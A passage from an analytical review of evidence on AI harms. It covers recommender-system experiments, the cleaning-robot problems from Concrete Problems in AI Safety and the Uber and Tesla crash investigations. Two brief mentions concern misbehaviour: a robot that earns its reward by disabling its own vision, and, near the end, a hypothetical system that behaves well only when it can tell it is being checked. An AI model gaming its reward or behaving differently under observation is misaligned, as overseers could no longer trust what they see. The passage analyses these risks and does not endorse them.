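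This is direct evidence that engagement is a poor proxy, at least for political posts. It is much weaker evidence about lasting attitudes, because people reported their feelings right after each tweet. It also counts against the idea that ranking isolates people from opposing views, since the share of political tweets from the other side rose from 11% to 16%.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's tweets by whether the user said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and it still included attacks on that side. It drew on only about 20 tweets per person, so the results don't show what a platform could do with millions, but they do suggest that asking people what they want has drawbacks.

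Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated how much engagement a site would lose if its ranking also rewarded credibility. He studied Reddit's main forum for American political news, using the site's published code to reconstruct the score that orders posts. Two posts with nearly equal scores are probably about equally interesting, so a jump in comments when one overtakes the other must come from its position. Moving from second place to first raised comments by 43.6%. Moehring used such effects to model how people would behave under other rankings. Ranking purely for each user's engagement would show people who already favored less credible publishers even more from those publishers. A ranking that also rewarded credibility could raise the average user's share of engagement with credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points, while reducing total engagement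 by 2.0%.

No user saw these rankings, and advertisers and regulators want credibility at least as much as users do. Still, the claim that engagement is a poor proxy is well supported. The estimate agrees with the Twitter result, and both match the common experience of clicking on things one would rather not have seen.

### Audits with automated accounts

Much of the public worry has been that YouTube leads viewers step by step to extremism. Researchers have mostly tested this with automated accounts that watch videos and record what YouTube recommends next. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, most of the studies it covers ignored personalization, so they tested a recommender with little or no user history to work from.

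Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained over 100,000 accounts, each of which watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece. They estimated a video's leaning from the people who tweeted about it:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

Here C and L count the well-known conservative and liberal figures whom those people followed. If they followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals, the slant is 0.5, which counts as center-right. The accounts then followed the "up next" recommendations from one video to another.

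In this first version, Haroon and colleagues reported that YouTube led users, especially right-leaning ones, to "increasingly radical content". The journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), is more careful. They found no meaningful rise in how extreme the recommendations were, but a growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels as the accounts went deeper into the recommendations, again mostly for right-leaning accounts.

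An account that always takes the recommendation shows where the recommender leads, but not what the viewer would have watched without it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) supplied that comparison. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom watched mostly far-right news. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from the history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top one.

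The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched such an account to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they persisted on the homepage.

This fits reallyeli's explanation better than Russell's, since a recommender that worked by making people more extreme would be unlikely to steer its most extreme viewers toward the center. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the whole gap to users' own preferences, which earlier recommendations may have helped form. Their data also start in October 2021, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they can't rule out that the earlier algorithm, which people had complained about, made viewers more extreme.

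Audits have a more basic limit because automated accounts have no opinions to change. Testing whether recommendations change people requires human participants. Audits can show what a recommender offers, though their findings vary. Auditors have reported a left-leaning algorithm on YouTube in the United States and a Republican skew on TikTok during the 2024 elections.

### Whether ranking changes attitudes

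During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for a random group of consenting users. Guess and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change over as much as three months. Related experiments reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that none of the experiments changed political attitudes.

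These are the strongest results against the claim that ranking changes attitudes, but the people studied had already used the ranked feed, perhaps for years. If the feed had influenced them through the accounts it led them to follow, turning it off would not undo that influence.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. They assigned feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the study, which lasted about seven weeks. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

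| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a chronological feed. This could explain why the Meta experiment found no effects.

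That may not be the whole explanation. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues checked for differences in traits such as age and education, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

People's views on current issues became more conservative, but there was no significant effect on which party they identified with or on affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Russell expected users to become more predictable, but nothing in the results shows that they did. X's ranking promoted conservative posts, and some readers seem to have found them persuasive, as newspaper readers might.

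Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. According to Northeastern University, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler toward the other party, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

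In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer version, assigning 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative added news from credible outlets, and another promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage.

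Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If polarization follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than one without it about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The gap between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, which Stray and colleagues compare to roughly two and a half years of the rise in American polarization. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler toward their own side. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

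With ten main outcomes, a result that just passes the usual significance test could be luck. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which makes that less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the effect could be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed.

The same experiment complicates the claim about proxies. With the altered feeds, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a company can apparently fail to maximize even active time. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly with the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. A company that perfectly served its users' stated wishes might therefore not choose a ranking that does a little good for society.

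Short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations seems to have a limited effect on polarization. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) let people pick up to five videos in one sitting. After each video, they offered either three from the same side and one from the other, or two from each. No experiment of this kind could detect an effect that builds slowly over years.

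All these experiments also miss the effects recommenders have by changing what people post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. People with a chronological feed then read the ruder posts too, so comparing them with people who have an algorithmic feed won't reveal the effect.

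The experiments therefore provide decent support for the claim that ranking can change attitudes slightly, on some platforms and some questions. They come nowhere near supporting Russell's suggestion that recommenders brought back fascism, a claim large enough to need its own evidence. They don't refute it either, because they mostly can't measure effects on whole societies.

### The sleep reminders

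The most surprising result comes from a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 it ran a campaign against unhealthy late-night viewing, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed 200,000 users, half of whom the platform had randomly assigned to receive the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a constant b to the score of each reminder video for these users:

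score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day. Even so, late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Those averages include many people who never received a reminder. About 18.5% of the treated group received one, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, dividing its average effect by this 16-point difference gives its effect on the people it reached, a rise of about 93% in late-night use.

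Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities because it rarely showed them any. When the campaign made it show them more, they watched, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. The change persisted and related kinds of video gained exposure afterwards, which supports this explanation. But in the following eight weeks, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations grew by only 0.6%, while that of games grew by 3.9%, which fits less well. Perhaps people who stay up later watch different things.

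On either reading, we learn more from the experiment about the proxy than about manipulation. The platform had asked people to sleep, but its recommender still scored videos by predicted viewing, likes and shares, so it used people's responses to that request to work out how to keep them watching. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender discovered a taste that users already had. This is the same explanation reallyeli gave, applied to a case where the outcome was the opposite of the campaign's stated purpose.

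### An experiment on whether recommenders seek to change people

None of these experiments tests whether a recommender chooses items because they will change the people who see them. Freitas-Groff had suggested giving one group a recommender, keeping another group away from it, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. This would test whether recommenders have the effect Russell described, but not whether they choose items in order to produce it. Reallyeli proposed giving a recommender a choice between two items, one that people are likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but polarizes the people who do click.

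To settle the matter, somebody would have to remove the payoff from changing people and then see whether the recommender behaves differently. One way to do it would be this:

1. Insert items into feeds at random and find some that change what people choose weeks later. Pair each with an item that is equally clickable, and that people tire of equally quickly, but that leaves their tastes alone. Hobbies would serve as well as politics and do less harm.
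2. Train two recommenders on the same data to maximize clicks over the same number of weeks. For one, count users' later clicks as they happened. For the other, replace them with the later clicks of similar users who saw the paired item instead, so that changing someone's taste earns nothing.
3. Give each recommender to a random group of users, and count how often it picks the item that changes tastes over its partner.

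If the recommender that benefits from the change picks those items more often, it seeks the change in the sense that matters for Russell's argument. If both pick them equally often, the simpler explanation is enough. Until someone runs a test like this, the claim that deployed recommenders seek to change their users rests on a sound theoretical argument and some simulations, with no direct evidence. Knowing that a company trains its system to look ahead doesn't settle whether the system seeks to change users. One of Freitas-Groff's readers made this point about Facebook's notifications, because the published paper didn't make clear whether a short-sighted system would have done as well.

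The experiment would have to be large, because most items probably change people very little. A common rule of thumb for comparing two click rates near p that differ by d is

showings needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 30.1% takes about 3.4 million showings per group, and more if many go to the same people. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied serves billions of recommendations a day, so it could collect that many within minutes. Having that much data also weakens Freitas-Groff's argument from noise.

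Researchers working without a platform's cooperation can use a browser extension to reorder posts after the platform has selected them, but the extension can't change what the platform's system learns from. These researchers also have to use small samples, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform may alter its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes YouTube's data on user activity as available only to social scientists who work for YouTube. Cooperation helps, but the company decides how much to share. Luo and colleagues had a randomized change to a real recommender and detailed logs of what followed, but the platform would not tell them the size of b.

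## The argument that failures in use are the best guide

Accident investigators usually get better access than that. When an automated car kills someone in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can examine the car's sensor data and cabin video, the driver's phone records and the company's staffing decisions. Some researchers think AI safety should start from investigations like these, because real failures often have causes that nobody would have put in a thought experiment. They have directed much of their criticism of thought experiments at a paper that was meant to make AI safety more practical.

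### The cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, complained that public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, which could make it needlessly speculative. Dario Amodei had been on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn five years earlier, and Paul Christiano was another of the six people who wrote the paper. They defined an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind and the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They then sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrated five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office:

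- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is faster than going around it.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every decision, such as whether a stray phone is rubbish.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
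- Distributional shift: habits the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two cases, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right but impractical to check often. In the last two, something goes wrong during learning.

The vase shows how they worked. A designer could penalize breaking vases, but could never list everything else the robot should leave alone. So the designer might penalize change in general, with a score like

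score = reward for the task − λ × (distance between the room now and the room at the start)

where λ sets how much change matters. But a robot with this score would also try to stop people from moving things. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing is better, except that suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalize the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. On that measure, a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit.

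Imagining a fictional robot exposes the flaws in a proposed definition within minutes, without anyone getting hurt. But it doesn't reveal which of the five problems is most common, or whether most real accidents belong on the list at all. Real cases can also test Amodei and colleagues' prediction that systems that only output recommendations have "relatively limited potential to cause harm".

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the robot to explain the same problems eight years later, although by then many real accidents could have served as examples.

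### Four real cases

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, looked for real failures that fitted the labels. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, they took three of the five problems and asked what each label left out.

Their first case is from Tempe, Arizona, where on the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a failure of safe exploration, because Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads to collect data for improving it. The label fits fairly well, and it directs attention to the software, which certainly failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman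 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown where she was heading. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for a second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard stops for false alarms. After that it still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only when this would prevent a crash, and not merely to soften one. A rough calculation shows what that rule cost. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a over a distance d hits at

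impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

The car was about 21 meters away and traveling at about 40 mph (17.9 meters per second). Braking at the software's limit of 0.71 g (about 7 meters per second squared) would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 11 mph. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take effect, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

The NTSB also looked beyond the software. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with its own. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the video, and the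 division had no dedicated safety manager. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained operators with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, but it had not prepared its software for jaywalkers.

Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause of the crash, which overstates the finding. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. The correction matters for assigning blame but matters less for the argument, because classifying the crash as an exploration problem would not have led anybody to ask why there was only one person in the car.

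Raji and Dobbe discuss Tesla under safe exploration too, since Tesla uses data from its customers' cars to improve its software. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S drove under a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. A technical account would include the facts that the car could not recognize the truck and that Brown could have taken over at any moment.

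Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* reports that federal defect investigators found no faulty part, because Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to work reliably against crossing traffic. Their inquiry looked only for defects, so it ended with nothing to fix. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention, which came from overreliance on the automation. Tesla's design contributed by letting him disengage for long periods. In 37 minutes of driving on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

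The other two cases are weaker. Netflix had released subscribers' film ratings for its prize contest, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to break the data's anonymity. A class action followed, and Netflix cancelled its next contest. Raji and Dobbe class the loss of privacy as a negative side effect. They argue that the label assumes a well-meaning designer who overlooked something, whereas companies sometimes know that what benefits them hurts others, and stop only when the law makes them. They suspect that Netflix would have carried on if American law did not protect video records unusually well. That is plausible, but the harm came from people releasing a dataset, not from anything an algorithm did. Amodei and colleagues had said that they supported work on privacy and were writing about something else, so it is a bit unfair to fault their label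 for not fitting a privacy case.

The last case is the Oncology Expert Advisor, a version of IBM's Watson on which a cancer center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Raji and Dobbe label it a scalable oversight problem because the developers had no direct access to what they really cared about. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and published studies. Raji and Dobbe say that the system therefore could not adapt when a new drug, approved in 2018 on results from only 55 patients, changed the treatment of lung cancer. They present the project's closure as a result, but the report they cite for the closure dates from 2017, before the drug was approved. No doctor trusted the system enough to use it on a patient, so the case was not an accident and looks more like oversight working, though at great expense.

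Four cases chosen to fit three labels can't show how often real accidents fall outside the list, but they do show that it omits some of the most important causes. Raji and Dobbe also say that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. But the NTSB devoted many pages to Uber's software, and Uber's simulations indicated that a later version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Better software alone could have saved the woman's life, and a second operator or Volvo's brakes probably could have too.

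### Accidents as failures of control

System safety is the engineering discipline that treats accidents as failures of a whole system of people, rules and machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies it to AI through seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. The most basic lesson is that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Designers should identify hazards, meaning states that could lead to an accident under bad enough conditions, and make sure somebody or something keeps the system out of them.

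A controller may be a program, a driver, a manager or a regulator. Every controller needs four things: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and an accurate enough model of it. Leveson thinks accidents often happen because the model doesn't match the process. The controller then acts wrongly, fails to act, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

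The findings from Tempe fit this scheme closely.

| Controller | What it could have done | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Brake | Its model had no jaywalkers, and it lost the woman's past positions |
| Operator | Take over | She was not observing the road |
| Uber's managers | Review the video, keep two people in the car | They seldom looked, and relied on one person to stay alert |
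| Arizona | Set conditions for testing | It had no safety-focused approval process |
| Federal regulator | Require and evaluate safety reports | Reports were voluntary |

The scheme also explains why people call the operator's error a cause when it was partly a result. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures get rarer. This effect, known as automation complacency, makes the safety of one part depend on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software fails in 1% of dangerous encounters, that Volvo's brakes would miss 20% of those failures, and that an attentive operator would miss 5%.

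| Arrangement | Software fails | Volvo's brakes fail | Operator fails | Crashes per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three working | 1% | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Brakes disabled | 1% | – | 5% | 5 |
| Operator also looks away a third of the time | 1% | – | 37% | 37 |
| Software twice as good, operator looks away two-thirds of the time | 0.5% | – | 68% | 34 |

The crash rate rises 37-fold with no change in the software. In the last row, the software fails half as often, but safety barely improves because the operator has learned to trust it. This is one good reason to distrust safety cases that simply multiply small probabilities, as Leveson does.

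Another of her lessons is that organizations drift toward danger, especially under pressure to cut costs. Uber's move from two operators to one is a clear example. Dobbe also stresses that the method applies even when there is no crash. He describes how Dutch authorities used automated risk profiles to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, some of whom lost their homes. The model of the process didn't include the effect of a false accusation on a family, so no safeguard addressed it.

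My main doubt about the approach, if a report could have one, would be hindsight.

After any crash, somebody can find a missing safeguard at every level, and the scheme gives little guidance on which one mattered most. A good safety culture does not guarantee safety either. Dobbe himself cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which happened in an industry famous for learning from accidents. He also admits that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to specify their hazards in advance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly accepts that parts of ordinary safety engineering apply to AI, but not that they are enough.

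### Cummings's lessons from driverless cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, became a senior adviser to the federal road safety regulator after years of designing and testing unmanned vehicles. In 2023 she drew five lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*:

- Automation moves human error from the driver's seat to the programming. People often blame drivers for 94% of crashes, but the regulator had said only that the driver's error was the last event in the chain.
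- Failures are hard to predict. Cars from many manufacturers brake hard for no obvious reason, and by May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints about this in two Tesla models.
- Statistical guesses are no substitute for judgment. A Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the car hit it.
- AI needs maintenance. Another Cruise car ran into an articulated bus because its model assumed a bus of normal length and rejected the laser data showing where the bus really ended.
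- AI affects the systems around it. Twenty Cruise cars lost their connection at once and trapped another driver among them.

Cummings's slides in *Deploying AI* present these as lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". She reasons that driverless cars and language models both make statistical guesses from training data, so both will fail when the world no longer matches that data.

The lessons about maintenance and surrounding systems seem the safest to transfer, because they depend on how organizations use AI and hardly at all on how capable it is. The third has held up less well. Cummings argued that language models have no real knowledge and cannot cope with missing information, which is hard to defend given their rapid progress since then. She also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you, but that contrast weakens as companies let models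 take actions. She still opposed a pause, which she called irresponsible, and wanted regulators with enough technical skill to set limits before companies cut corners.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan, who had helped break the anonymity of the Netflix data, later based a general forecast on past deployment. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. If they are right, institutions will have time to notice failures and respond. They therefore favor resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover, over drastic measures designed for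 a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position that November. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They write that people resist driverless cars, for example, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, so the delay now comes from society and not the technology.

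The obvious reply is that past technologies such as electricity lacked the feature people worry about in AI, the ability to do the research that improves it. If AI takes over AI research, the next invention may no longer have to wait for people, and the time factories took to install electric motors will be a poor guide. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, more or less concedes this, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Past technologies can't show whether such a discontinuity will occur.

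Kapoor and colleagues have started to test it directly. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is useful evidence that agents could not yet do such work, but it comes from watching new systems closely, not from the history of electricity. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

### Whether ordinary harms could add up

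Narayanan and Kapoor find some reassurance in the past, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that similar harms could lead to something much worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

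In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are full of security holes. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments too busy at home to cooperate slide into war, though each problem might have been manageable alone.

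A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let D be the accumulated damage to society, h the new damage each year and r the fraction that society repairs:

D(next year) = (1 − r) × D(this year) + h

Accumulated damage levels off at h/r, where h is the new damage each year and r is the fraction repaired each year. Suppose a society repairs 10% of its damage each year and collapses if the total reaches 50. With 2 units of new damage a year, the total never passes 20. With 6, it would level off at 60, so the society collapses after about 17 years. The two societies don't differ dramatically in their early years. The danger is greater if damage also slows repair, which is roughly what Kasirzadeh means by systems that fail together.

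So the strongest reply is that societies repair themselves, and she doesn't estimate whether harm is happening faster than repair. She considers a version of this objection, that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is an awkward example, because it spread everywhere and civilization survived it. The Dutch benefits case is also mixed evidence. The harm was terrible and lasted too long, but a court struck down a related profiling system and the data protection agency investigated.

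Besides ordinary harms, her scenario relies on advanced dangers such as AI that helps small laboratories make deadlier pathogens and networks of hijacked devices that act as agents. Without these, it is harder to see how fake videos could lead to the end of civilization. Still, if she is even partly right, the record of narrow systems is direct evidence about existential risk.

### Accidents that nobody survives to investigate

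After an accident, a board can report on what went wrong and a company can add safeguards, such as a second operator. No one could do this after an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes such a catastrophe as "the point where we failed".

Even a small chance of such an accident changes the case for trial and error. If a technology becomes safe only after n accidents, and each has a probability q of being unrecoverable, then

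P(surviving long enough to learn) = (1 − q)ⁿ

For cars, the chance that society cannot recover from a given accident (q) is zero, so the number of accidents (n) can be large, and it has been. Cummings counted at least 25 deaths linked to automated driving in the United States by 2023. If q were 2% and society needed 20 accidents to learn from, it would have only about a two-thirds chance of recovering from all of them.

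Learning from failures is also slow, even when humanity survives them. The NTSB adopted its findings on Brown's death in September 2017 and made recommendations to Tesla and other manufacturers. In March 2019 a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, also drove under a truck crossing its path, killing its driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that the car's design permitted it. This time it also faulted the federal regulator for not developing a way to check manufacturers' safeguards. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* raises the same problem about AI policy. Amodei wants to begin with transparency laws, which would supply evidence for stricter rules later, but he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, and governments seldom move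 that fast.

Defenders of system safety can rightly answer part of this by saying that engineers can analyze hazards before anything goes wrong, and that minor incidents often have the same causes as disasters. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. These violations were warnings of the Tempe crash and killed no one, and regular checks of the video would probably have found more.

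The main disagreement is over whether advanced AI would provide warnings like these. Accumulating harms should provide plenty, and so should an AI that makes clumsy mistakes, like the driverless truck in Bostrom's story. A system that behaves well whenever it can tell that someone is checking would provide far fewer, and engineers reviewing its record would have much less evidence than Uber's managers did.

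## How the split between AI ethics and AI safety affected what was cited

Writers on advanced AI risk seldom cited the public crash reports from Tempe and Delray Beach, or the many published studies of faulty software in hospitals and courts. The reasons were partly social. Many of the people who collected these cases belonged to the AI ethics community, and they tended to think that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from their work. They had little interest in offering their cases as evidence of a danger they considered imaginary, and people in AI safety rarely looked for such cases.

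### Crawford and Calo's blind spot

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016) complained in *Nature* that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI, yet researchers had "no agreed methods" for assessing its effects on people over time. They described three usual responses: companies did enough to satisfy the law and the press, designers consulted a product's likely users, and commentators ran thought experiments. They thought all three had some value, but that thought experiments had taken over the public debate. One, for which they cited Bostrom, was about a superintelligence that rules or destroys humanity. Another was the trolley problem, about whether to let five people die or sacrifice one, which commentators had applied to driverless cars. Crawford and Calo pointed out that the trolley problem gives little help in deciding how safe a car should be before it goes on the road,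 the question that later mattered in Tempe.

Baum (2016) quotes Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Their most instructive example is a 2015 study of a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the training records as needing further care.

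| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complications in the hospital's records | 5% | 10% |
| Complications if doctors send them home | 20% | 10% |

A program that learns from the first row will treat asthma as a good sign. Its predictions are accurate as long as the hospital keeps sending these patients to intensive care, but if a doctor follows its advice, they lose the care that made the predictions accurate. One of Karnofsky's readers had worried about this gap between what will happen and what will happen if people act on the prediction. The case would also have illustrated distributional shift at least as well as a robot on a factory floor, and it came from real patients' records. Crawford and Calo instead used it to argue that researchers should study hospital guidelines and insurance policies along with the software.

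### Acemoglu's article and Alexander's reply

In *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the *Washington Post* in July 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that almost all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and that the effects were already bad enough (Acemoglu, 2021). He listed lost jobs, surveillance of warehouse workers and of Uyghurs in China, biased algorithms in American courts, and damage to public debate on social media. He ended by urging people to recognize these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

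The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Acemoglu in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that AI can be dangerous both now and later. Hurricanes and wildfires today are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100. Alexander was right about the logic. A more charitable reading of Acemoglu is that people have limited attention and should focus on harms they can see. But that argument depends on worry about superintelligence drawing attention away from those harms, which Acemoglu didn't try to show.

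Alexander also checked the evidence on jobs, which Acemoglu had called possibly the most ominous effect. Acemoglu had written that firms which increase their AI adoption by 1% reduce hiring by about 1%. The paper behind this claim, which he co-wrote, found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for other positions, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Both findings can be true, for instance if the people one firm doesn't hire find similar work at another, but only the second bears on whether AI was putting people out of work in general. That October, Acemoglu (2021) wrote in *Harms of AI*, a set of slides for a talk, that there were not enough data to settle the hopes and fears about narrow AI.

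Some people in AI safety set aside the record of narrow systems for a reason quite different from Bostrom's. Alexander admitted that he put down a lot of research on narrow AI because he found it unconvincing. He thought that controlling weak systems was a "trial run" for controlling strong ones. For example, methods that reveal how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might one day reveal whether a much more capable system is hiding its goals. But he saw most harms from narrow AI as the kind that useful technologies usually bring, just as electricity powers surveillance and put lamplighters out of work. He thought superintelligence would be a new kind of actor, with ethics that people only partly control, and that it was therefore fair for some people to worry about it separately.

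### The pause letter

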